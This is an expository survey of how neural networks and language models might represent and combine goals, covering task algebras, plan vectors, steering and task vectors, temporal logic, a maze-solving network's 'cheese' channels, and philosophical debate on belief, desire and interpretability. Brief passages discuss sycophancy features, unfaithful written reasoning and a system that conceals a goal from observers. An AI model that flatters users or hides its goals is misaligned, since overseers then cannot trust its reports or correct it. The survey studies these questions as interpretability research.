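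The programs combine relations between objects, such as "in" and "on", with terms for time, such as "then" and "until". In a simple throwing game, the player must hold a ball, then the ball must be in flight, and then it must land in the bin. Ignoring the specific objects involved, the programs contained 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and half of the structures appeared only once. In one of the more unusual games, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

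Davidson and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new games by altering and recombining existing ones. It keeps those that score well on a measure of human likeness, which it learned by comparing the real games with randomly damaged copies. When 100 other people rated the games, generated games of the same general type as a real one did not differ significantly from real games on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. The raters found games of types that no participant had invented less human-like and harder to understand. The parts of these games made sense individually but did not always form a coherent goal.

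A language with reusable parts can therefore describe people's goals well. This doesn't show that people represent their goals in such a language, because the researchers designed the language and translated the goals into it.

### Logic on value functions

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually have to retrain a network for each new goal, because the goal affects the network only through the reward. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this for one class of tasks. Their agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each choice. An ordinary value function reflects only the best goal available. Theirs has a separate value, *Q*, for every place where the agent could finish, so one can combine tasks A and B place by place:

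- A and B: min(*Q*_A, *Q*_B)
- A or B: max(*Q*_A, *Q*_B)
- not A: *Q*_all + *Q*_none − *Q*_A

Here *Q*_all belongs to a task in which every finishing place is desirable, and *Q*_none to one in which none is.

Suppose a robot can finish in the centre of any of four rooms. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its total reward, finishing in a desired room adds 2, and finishing in any other room subtracts another 0.1. The robot is 14 steps from the centre of the top left room, 2 from the top right, 20 from the bottom left and 10 from the bottom right. It has learned the tasks "top" and "left". The top left room is desired in both, so its value is 2 − 14 × 0.1 = 0.6.

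| Room | All | None | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Top right | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom right | 1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.0 |

The robot goes to the room with the highest value in the column for its task. This is the top left room for "top and left", the top right for "top or left" and the bottom right for "not top", although the robot never trained on any of these three tasks. Earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging, which here would give 0.75 for the top right room and 0.6 for the top left, so the robot would wrongly go to the top right.

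Two learned tasks can be combined in 16 ways in this world, including "top or left, but not both". Nangue Tasse and colleagues also used the method in a video game. Networks that had learned from the screen image to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect only blue squares.

In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved that every value in such a table comes from either the "all" column or the "none" column. A task is therefore just a set of desired finishing places. "And" gives the places that two sets share, "or" gives the places in either set, and "not" gives the places outside a set. An agent needs to learn only the "all" and "none" values, however many places there are.

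This also shows how little the operators can express. "And" selects one place that fits both descriptions, so it can't tell the robot to visit two places. "Not top" rules out finishing in a top room but not walking through one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the algebra is designed for reaching a goal by the shortest path, and proposes an extension that accounts for safety.

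The proofs also assume that chance plays no part in what an action does. If a door leads at random to one of two rooms, going through it is a good choice for a robot that would accept either room but a poor one for a robot that wants a particular room. The robot can't work this out from separate values for the two rooms. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that, in the worst case, each possible set of desired places has a different best action, and 16 places have 65,535 such sets. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the combined policies stayed close to the best possible in some worlds where actions had random outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that the policies got worse as the robot slipped more often, and suspect that "not" is especially prone to error because it mixes three learned estimates, whereas min and max return one of their inputs.

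The designers built in all of the composition here. The networks learned values, and a formula outside them did the combining.

### Plans that add and subtract

Compositional plan vectors rely more on training. In Devin, Geng and colleagues' *Plan Arithmetic* (2019), a network represents a whole task as the sum of the vectors for its parts. For example, if [2, 1] represents taking a red cube out of a box and [1, 3] represents putting a yellow cube in, then [3, 4] represents doing both. Once the red cube is out, the system subtracts the vector for what it has done so far. The result, [3, 4] − [2, 1] = [1, 3], is the vector for putting the yellow cube in. The part of the network that chooses actions receives only this difference and the current scene.

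The network learned from pairs of demonstrations of the same task, with no labels for the steps. Its design included the subtraction, and its training usually included a penalty if the vectors for two parts of a demonstration did not add up to the vector for the whole. But the network never trained on the sum of two separate demonstrations, so its success on such sums comes partly from what it learned.

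They tested this in a simple world where an agent chops trees, breaks rocks, builds houses, and makes and eats bread. Given the sum of two one-skill tasks, the best version did both 76 per cent of the time. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time on sums of two two-skill tasks, but only 30 per cent on sums of two four-skill tasks. Without any additional penalties, success on two one-skill tasks fell to 31 per cent. But in a simulation of a robot arm, the version without penalties did almost as well as the full version (52 against 56 per cent), while similar networks that did not subtract their progress succeeded 9 to 24 per cent of the time. At least in that setting, the subtraction was apparently enough to make the network learn vectors whose sums represent combined tasks.

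### Following new instructions

Riveland and Pouget relied less on built-in arithmetic. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (2024), they used a set of 50 simple tasks from psychology, such as responding in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. A pretrained language model converted each task's written instructions into a vector, which a recurrent network received along with the stimuli. They trained each network on 45 of the tasks and tested it on the other five.

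With the best language model, the networks were right 83 per cent of the time on average when they first tried a new task. The figure was 39 per cent for networks with an unrelated code for each task, and 88 per cent for networks with hand-made codes for the features that tasks share.

The activations help explain this. In the best networks, one direction distinguished responding to the stronger stimulus from responding to the weaker one, and another distinguished between two input channels. Both directions also applied to a combination the network had never practised, "weaker, channel 1", on which it was right 82 per cent of the time. A network that used a version of GPT-2 had no consistent direction for stronger and weaker, and was right only 6 per cent of the time. Riveland and Pouget could also build the code for a new task from the codes for familiar ones:

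(weaker, channel 1) = (weaker, channel 2) − (stronger, channel 2) + (stronger, channel 1)

This worked much better with codes that came from language than with unrelated ones.

The shared directions emerged in training, but the recurrent network was given some of the structure. The instructions were already compositional, and the best language model had received extra training on the logical relations between sentences. The tasks are also closer to rules for responding than to goals in the sense of states of affairs to bring about.

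Another experiment suggests that the vectors are not a shared language. When one network described a task in words, a second network that had not trained on the task was right 78 per cent of the time. It was right only 28 per cent of the time when it received the first network's task vector instead, even though the two networks had the same design.

### Sums in language models

Researchers can steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations. To make a steering vector for brevity, for example, they subtract the average activations for ordinary prompts from the average for the same prompts with "be concise" at the end. Adding this vector should make answers shorter. If the model represents such properties compositionally, adding the vectors for two properties should produce both effects.

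Adding the vectors for two tasks sometimes makes a model do both. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) combined a vector for producing antonyms with one for translating English into French. The sum was competitive with a vector trained specifically to produce French antonyms.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, got much worse results from adding steering vectors. They tried to make Qwen3-8B meet two requirements at once, such as answering in German and using 10 to 50 words. Adding two vectors satisfied both requirements in only 0.5 per cent of cases, and the output was mostly broken. Written instructions satisfied both in 71.8 per cent of cases.

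They then trained an artificial token for each requirement and another for "and", to go between two requirements. They kept the model and the requirement tokens fixed while training "and", so that the new token could not change what the requirements meant. The "and" token succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time on pairs left out of its training, compared with 66.4 per cent for the ordinary word "and". It also succeeded 59.5 per cent of the time with three requirements, though it was trained only on pairs.

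This is fairly good evidence that the model can use a general operator for joining requirements, but the researchers chose to include such an operator and trained it for that purpose. The operator also doesn't work exactly like "and". The order of the requirements should make no difference, but it changed accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points for pairs and 25.5 for triples.

The result of 0.5 per cent probably understates how well adding vectors works, because steering vectors of this kind were already known to do poorly on exact requirements even when used one at a time. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used a looser measure of brevity and added each vector at the layer where it worked best individually, which was an early layer for language and usually a middle one for brevity. Four models with 8 billion to 70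 billion parameters could then answer both briefly and in another language. The method was less reliable when the two vectors were further from perpendicular, which makes sense because adding one of two overlapping vectors also changes the strength of the other.

Researchers can also add changes to a model's weights. They train copies of a model on different tasks, subtract the original weights from each, and add the differences, called task vectors, back to the original. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested whether the effects add up as well. If they do, the numbers that the merged model assigns to possible next tokens, before converting them into probabilities, should be

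merged = trained on A + trained on B − original

They measured how far the merged model departed from this prediction, relative to how much merging had changed the original model. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, code and safety training interfered with each other more than code and mathematics training did. The gap was 6 percentage points on prompts about code but almost zero on prompts about mathematics.

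The difference also depended on the prompt's format. It was 6.9 points on a public set of code prompts, but 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the format used in training. A test in the training format could therefore miss the interference. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026) reports a more positive result, with 7 of 12 merged models doing better than both of the models they came from. However, each merger combined two models trained on the same skill in different ways, so the result is weak evidence about combining different goals.

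Nobody trained the models to make these sums work, so where they do work, the additive structure emerged during training. But in every case a researcher added the codes, so the experiments show that the codes for two properties can be combined. They don't show that the model ever combines two goals of its own this way.

### "A then B" and "B then A"

A sum loses the order of goals just as it loses the order of words, and so do min and max. In Devin and colleagues' world of trees and rocks, there are 780 ordered sequences of up to four skills, with repeats allowed, but only 125 combinations if order is ignored. A sum of skill vectors can therefore distinguish at most 125 of the 780 sequences.

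Sometimes the world determines the order. If the box must be empty before the yellow cube can go in, the red one has to come out first. Devin and colleagues left the network to learn this. A follow-up, *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (2022), treats the lack of order as an advantage because it avoids imposing an unnecessary order. But if the plan is to tell the owner and switch off the alarm, nothing about the world determines which comes first.

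The success with French antonyms also depended on a task where order hardly matters. Translating the opposite of "hot" into French usually gives the same word as taking the opposite of the French for "hot". Order matters more for other operations. Removing the first letter of "key" and then reversing the rest gives "ye", while reversing the word and then removing the first letter gives "ek". A single sum of vectors for "remove" and "reverse" is the same in either order, so it can't specify which operation comes first. A tensor product could, by binding each operation to a role such as "first" or "second".

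Exceptions are also hard to express by addition. In a plan vector, subtracting "chop a tree" means that the agent has already chopped one, not that it should leave the trees alone. Conditions are difficult even for networks that receive written instructions. Riveland and Pouget's networks did worse on tasks with instructions such as "respond to the first stimulus if it is stronger, and otherwise do not respond", partly because the more complicated sentences were harder to understand.

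The programs for invented games handle order with "then" and exceptions with "not". The closest equivalent for networks is linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually" and "always" to "and", "or" and "not". "The key, then the door, and never the vault" becomes:

eventually (key and eventually door) and always not vault

Software can convert this formula into a finite-state machine that keeps track of progress:

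1. Aim for the key and avoid the vault. On getting the key, go to state 2.
2. Aim for the door and avoid the vault. On reaching the door, go to state 3.
3. The task is complete.

Reversing the order of the task swaps the goals of the first two states. A condition in the task becomes a branch, so the machine moves to a different state if, say, an alarm sounds.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe a system of this kind called Skill Machines, which Nangue Tasse and others introduced in 2024. In each state, the system uses the Boolean algebra to choose a goal, and it keeps a separate record of any broken constraints. It can deliver coffee to an office before picking up the mail, or avoid the decorations on its way, without training on the particular task.

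Other researchers give the network more of the formula. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) supply a sequence of Boolean formulas that correspond to steps through the machine, and the network learns to encode their structure. In a 2026 version, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues added an attention mechanism so that the network can take later subgoals into account.

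Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, found that it worked better to give the network only the current subgoal and what to avoid. This presumably helps because each step looks familiar even when the whole task is long. The disadvantage is that a robot told only to fetch a key can't choose the key nearest to the door. Guo and colleagues also note that earlier methods could not recognise when a subgoal was impossible and the agent should try an alternative, which an "or" between goals ought to allow.

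In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) argue that the problem is maximising reward at all. A value function ties what an agent has learned to a particular reward, so it may become useless when the goal or the world changes. They propose instead predicting how likely the agent is to achieve each goal without breaking a constraint, and where and when it will finish. If it has a 90 per cent chance of getting the key and then an 80 per cent chance of reaching the door from there, the plan has a 72 per cent chance of success. Order matters because the second prediction starts from where the first one ends. The Boolean algebra shows that value functions can still be compositional in some cases, but its guarantees don't cover sequences or chance.

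All these methods for handling order depend on structure their designers supplied. In Skill Machines, for example, a symbolic program keeps track of the sequence, and the learned part carries out one step at a time. A more informative test of language models would be to train a token for "then", as Radevski and colleagues did for "and". If the token worked for new pairs of goals in both orders, the model would have to represent each pair in a way that preserves its order.

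## What marks a represented state as a goal

In the experiments on combining goals, researchers knew which vectors represented goals because they had chosen or trained them for that purpose. Someone examining an unfamiliar network has no such labels, so they may find that it represents an open vault without learning whether opening the vault is one of its goals.

In episode 26 of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put beer there. Both concern beer in the fridge, but if there is none, a person with the belief should change their mind, while a person with the intention should go to the shop. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires and intentions are supposed to make the world fit them.

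### The belief box and the desire box

Fodor's account of propositional attitudes separates the content from the attitude. On this account, believing that the door is open and wanting it to be open both involve having an inner sentence of the same type, which means that the door is open. The two attitudes differ in whether the thinker uses the sentence in the way typical of beliefs or of desires. Philosophers often explain this with Stephen Schiffer's image of a thinker with a "belief box" and a "desire box", where the same sentence can go into either.

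The belief and desire boxes stand for functional roles, not places in the brain. A sentence is in the belief box if it has the causes and effects of a belief. Suppose the sentence is OPEN(DOOR). In the belief box, it should appear when the thinker sees an open door, disappear when they see that the door is shut, and lead them to walk through the doorway if they want to be outside. In the desire box, it should remain when they see that the door is shut, and lead them to fetch the key if they believe that the key opens the door.

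Using the same sentence for a belief and a desire lets a thinker compare what they want with what they believe and stop when the two match. With unrelated codes, they would need a separate link for every possible goal to tell when they had reached it. The account therefore predicts that a network with a language of thought would code a content in much the same way whatever its attitude to that content. There is a little evidence for this in language models, since the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found are also active outside planning. But the more similar the codes are, the less a researcher can tell from them whether the network believes the content or wants it to be true.

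### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even after identifying the whole proposition, researchers would still need to determine the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents that banks often deny loans to members of some group might believe this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it to work out what would follow.

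Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, which would list a system's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the currently active attitudes, or only the most important ones. A more ambitious log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

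Chalmers stresses that a system can have attitudes without having a language of thought or being built around beliefs and desires. He uses "attitude" broadly enough to include a map's representation of where things are. In this sense, a thermostat also has attitudes if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mind.

A log that describes a network's goals in English could give a false impression of how the network represents them. An accurate log for the Sokoban-playing network might list two goals, pushing one box to the left-hand target and another to the right-hand one. The network's map of arrows contains no clear order for the boxes, but a reader of the log would naturally assume that the network had put these steps in order.

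### How close current methods come

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents. Information is what the state correlates with in the world, and use is what the state makes the system do. Most methods in this field were designed to find something like beliefs and are harder to apply to goals.

Probes rely mainly on information. To train one, researchers need to know the right answers, which is easy if the question is whether a key is in a chest. For a goal probe, the right answers would be the network's actual goals, which are what the researchers are trying to discover. Propositional probes assemble whole propositions, but these still describe how a text says things are. Goals also correlate poorly with the facts, since people mostly aim at things that are not yet the case.

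The labels could instead come from how the networks were trained. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of networks trained with sparse rewards from those of networks trained with frequent rewards, and took sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. This method doesn't require knowing the goal, but it assumes that a particular kind of training produces a particular kind of motivation.

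Causal tracing identifies a representation by how the model uses it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and others gave the language model GPT-J a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, scrambled the activations for the tower's name, and then restored the original activations layer by layer to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". They found that a middle layer was important, and by editing it they made the model place the tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. Chalmers thinks the method might extend to goals through prompts such as "My goal is that …", but nobody had shown this when he wrote. The method also tests only one proposition at a time, so it could not discover a goal that the researcher had not thought of.

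Sparse autoencoders are better suited to such discoveries, but their features are mostly concepts, and the labels can be ambiguous. For example, Chalmers points out that Claude 3 Sonnet's sycophancy feature might represent the concept of sycophancy, a habit of flattering people, or an explicit goal of flattering them. A language model's feature for wanting may also become active because the model is reading about someone who wants something, in which case the model itself may have no corresponding desire.

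In written reasoning, the attitude is often explicit, as in "I want to reach the door" or "the key is probably in the hall". Chalmers thinks such reasoning could be the easiest kind of thought log, but only if the text is faithful and reasonably complete, which it often isn't.

### Whether there are separate beliefs and desires to find

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks have no discrete beliefs or desires. They began by observing that common sense treats these states as separate causes. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at the office. On the common-sense view, she might go there only because of the emails, even though she also wants to see her assistant.

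Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 propositions were true, such as that dogs have fur, and another on the same propositions plus one more, that fish have eggs. Each network stored all its propositions in the same set of weights, and the extra proposition changed weights throughout the network. No part of either network could count as its belief that dogs have fur. It also made no sense to ask which stored belief had caused a particular answer, because every answer depended on all of them. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them.

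Meng's experiment partly counts against this picture. Editing part of GPT-J changed what it produced about the Eiffel Tower, including related advice, so the information was more separable than in the networks of 1990. But Chalmers notes that the edit was fragile, since the edited model did not supply "the Eiffel Tower" when given a prompt about a tower in Rome. What the researchers changed was less general than an ordinary belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

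The evidence against the argument is stronger for activations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in a Claude model's activations, the number of legs it gave usually changed accordingly. McCoy and colleagues changed single constituents of a sentence, with similarly specific effects. These representations are separate causes in the sense meant by Ramsey and colleagues, who anticipated this reply and objected that activations come and go, whereas a person keeps a belief even while asleep.

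That is a reasonable objection for long-standing beliefs, but it matters less for the goal of reaching a particular square, which only has to last until the task is over. One could test Alice's case on a network by giving it two reasons to go left, removing the representation of each in turn, and checking which removal changes its choice. The objection is stronger for lasting tendencies that training produces, such as a tendency to please the user. Such a tendency could be spread across the weights and influence every action without ever appearing in a log of active states.

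### A marker, a place or a causal role

Suppose that a network does have separate representations of what it aims at. It might distinguish them from its other representations in several ways.

- A marker. The network adds a vector for "wanted" to the vector for a content, much as language models add binding tags to names. Moving the marker from "door open" to "door locked" should make the network try to lock the door, and the same marker should work for any content.
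- A place. Certain channels or directions hold goals, and whatever the network puts there becomes one. A satnav works like this, since it gives directions to whatever address is in its destination field.
- A causal role alone. The goal has no special marker or place, and it differs from a belief only in how the rest of the network uses it.

A marker, such as a vector for "wanted", or a place reserved for goals would mark a state as a goal only if it also had the right causal role in behaviour. If either existed, a researcher could learn to recognise it once and then read goals directly. With only the causal role to go on, they would have to work out what each representation does.

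The thermostat shows why it can be difficult to identify a goal. The room is at 60 degrees, the setting is 70, and the heater is on. Changing the stored reading from 60 to 80 switches the heater off, and so does changing the setting from 70 to 50. A researcher cannot tell from the immediate effect of either change which number is the goal. The later effects differ because the sensor soon corrects the false reading and the heater comes back on, whereas the new setting stays and keeps the heater off until the room cools to 50.

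### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest cases of an apparent goal that researchers could move. It studies a convolutional network that steers a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

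Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. A simple statistical model predicted which route the network would choose from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese both in a straight line and in steps. It was right 82.4 per cent of the time, while always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. For the same number of steps, the network was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

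Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese's position in the network's activations. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In eleven of them, high numbers showed where the cheese was. They replaced these eleven channels with the same channels from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move at the fork changed. It did in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's position.

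When Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. They measured success by the average probability of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

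Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the mouse would behave the same way if the channels held only a belief about where the cheese was and the rest of the network had a fixed tendency to approach cheese. The channels resemble the thermostat's reading more than its setting, because the network recomputes them from the picture of the maze before every move. They would go back to representing the real cheese's position as soon as the researchers stopped editing them. When the edited position was far from the corner, the mouse often ignored it, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far away. The channels seem to supply the position, while something else determines whether the mouse goes there.

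Later experiments changed the network's preferences more directly, but they are also hard to interpret. Alex Turner, one of the researchers, computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network ignore the cheese. This could equally mean that the cheese was no longer a goal or that the network no longer detected it. A "top right vector" attracted the mouse to that corner, and the two vectors could be combined to some extent, which suggests that the tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner are at least partly separable.

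A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze with several things to collect. It found that regions of strong negative activation marked the places of interest and became much more positive as the mouse collected things. It did not find a specialised channel for each target. These activations are a little more like a representation of goals, because they change when a target is collected, but a map of what is still in the maze would change too.

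The same ambiguity affects language models. Arghal and colleagues decoded the approximate position of the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it moved through a grid, and they describe the decoded map as the model's beliefs. The prompt labelled that square as the goal, so the probe may have detected only where the labelled square was. One could test this by telling the model to avoid the square instead. If the probe's output stayed the same, that would suggest the probe is decoding a belief about the square's position. If another part of the activations changed with the instruction, and did so in the same way for many different squares, it would be a better candidate for a marker of the model's goal.

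### Desires and intentions in language models

Function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms, look more like goals than a decoded position does. Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), suggest that these vectors have the direction of fit of an intention, because adding one can start a task, and disrupting one can stop it, across many different texts.

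Reliably causing a behavior may not be enough to make a representation a goal. Pressing a car's accelerator reliably makes it go faster, but the pedal's position does not represent a state the car is trying to bring about. A goal should also lead a system to use different means in different circumstances. If a function vector for antonyms made a model look for another way to convey the opposite when the obvious word was forbidden, the case for calling the vector an intention would be much stronger.

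Williams later compared two kinds of representation with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. The representations are function vectors and the features that influence a model's choice of output, including those for planned rhymes. Friedman and Duede (2026) summarise his results in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

| Property of intentions | Williams's assessment |
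|---|---|
| They have the function of bringing something about | Plausibly met |
| They can concern things in the future | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| They can be abstract, so that many outcomes would satisfy them | Met |
| They involve commitment, and resist reconsideration | Doubtful |
| They work together with other intentions in larger plans | Partly met |

In the abstract on his PhilPeople page, he calls the overall result mixed. The doubt about commitment comes from rhyming couplets, in which a model that had apparently chosen one final word was still influenced by another candidate. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and carry out their first plan in ways that leave the backup open. This is a fair point, but it shows only that a model could be committed to one word while still being influenced by another. Positive evidence of commitment could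 come from testing whether the model keeps its first choice while both words remain possible and switches only when something rules out that choice.

Whether a state counts as a desire depends heavily on the definition. Friedman and Duede describe one account, from Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, in which a desire is a state with content and causal powers that disposes a system to bring that content about, given its beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adopt another, which lists eight typical features and requires a system to have enough of them. Three of the features are taking pleasure in the thing desired, believing that it is good, and paying attention to information about it. A language model might satisfy the first definition without feeling any pleasure, and it is unclear how many of the eight features would be enough for the second.

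Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into whether models have inner representations and whether they have suitable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions of several theories of representation. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models use these representations, because the evidence did not clearly show that the representations of truth found in models guide their behavior.

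Friedman and Duede think probes also miss finer distinctions. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence. Both states can guide action, and a probe for truth might respond to both. Telling them apart usually requires changing the stakes or the evidence, because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief should not. Goals raise a similar problem. A model following a user's instruction may represent the intended outcome in the same way as one that has that outcome as its own goal. The two should behave differently if the user withdraws the instruction, so identifying what the representation is depends partly on observing behaviour in varied situations.

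### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers think a system can have goals even if no inner state represents them. On this view, called interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that even very simple creatures could qualify, and that interpretationism does not require consciousness. The best-known version is Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as an agent when this helps to predict its behaviour.

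Researchers have turned the idea into a measurement. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and others score behaviour by how well one can predict it by assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal. Suppose a mouse has to turn left or right and the cheese is on the left. If it turns left 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction of this kind gives "left" a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a random guess. The score is the average improvement on a logarithmic scale:

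0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

A mouse that turned at random would score 0. One that always turned left would score 1, even if it did so out of habit and didn't care about cheese. The measure can distinguish the habit from the goal only if someone moves the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer would struggle to tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, or, if there is no cheese in the maze, whether the mouse is looking for some or wandering about. They also argue that a goal need not have an inner representation. A mouse might be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and different systems might pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms.

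One study tested whether goals can be detected in a network's weights. It trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the tasks gave the networks nothing to pursue and separately trained networks can do the same thing with quite different weights. Researchers can also investigate a single network's goal by comparing its activations in different situations, which this experiment did not attempt.

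Experiments can resolve some ambiguities about a network's goal. In the training mazes, the cheese was always close to the corner, so an observer could not have told which of the two the maze-solving network was heading for. Moving the cheese revealed that the network had tendencies towards both. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment will settle every such question, since there is always a more specific description of the goal, but this is also true of people's goals.

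Interpretationism can treat goals as objective. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call objective interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They reject the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, which is roughly how Xu and Rivera describe Dennett's view in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them. In the same way, a system's desires exist if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. On this view, a language model could really want something even if a search of its activations found no sentence, marker or place for that desire.

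If they are right, failing to find a goal inside a network would not show that it had none. But "behaviour" must then include what the system would do in untried situations. Otherwise, a system that successfully concealed a goal would not count as having it. Evidence from inside a network can help predict such behaviour, but only if researchers look for the right thing. In the maze-solving network, for example, finding the cheese channels would not have been enough, because they would track the cheese whether or not the network was also drawn to the corner.
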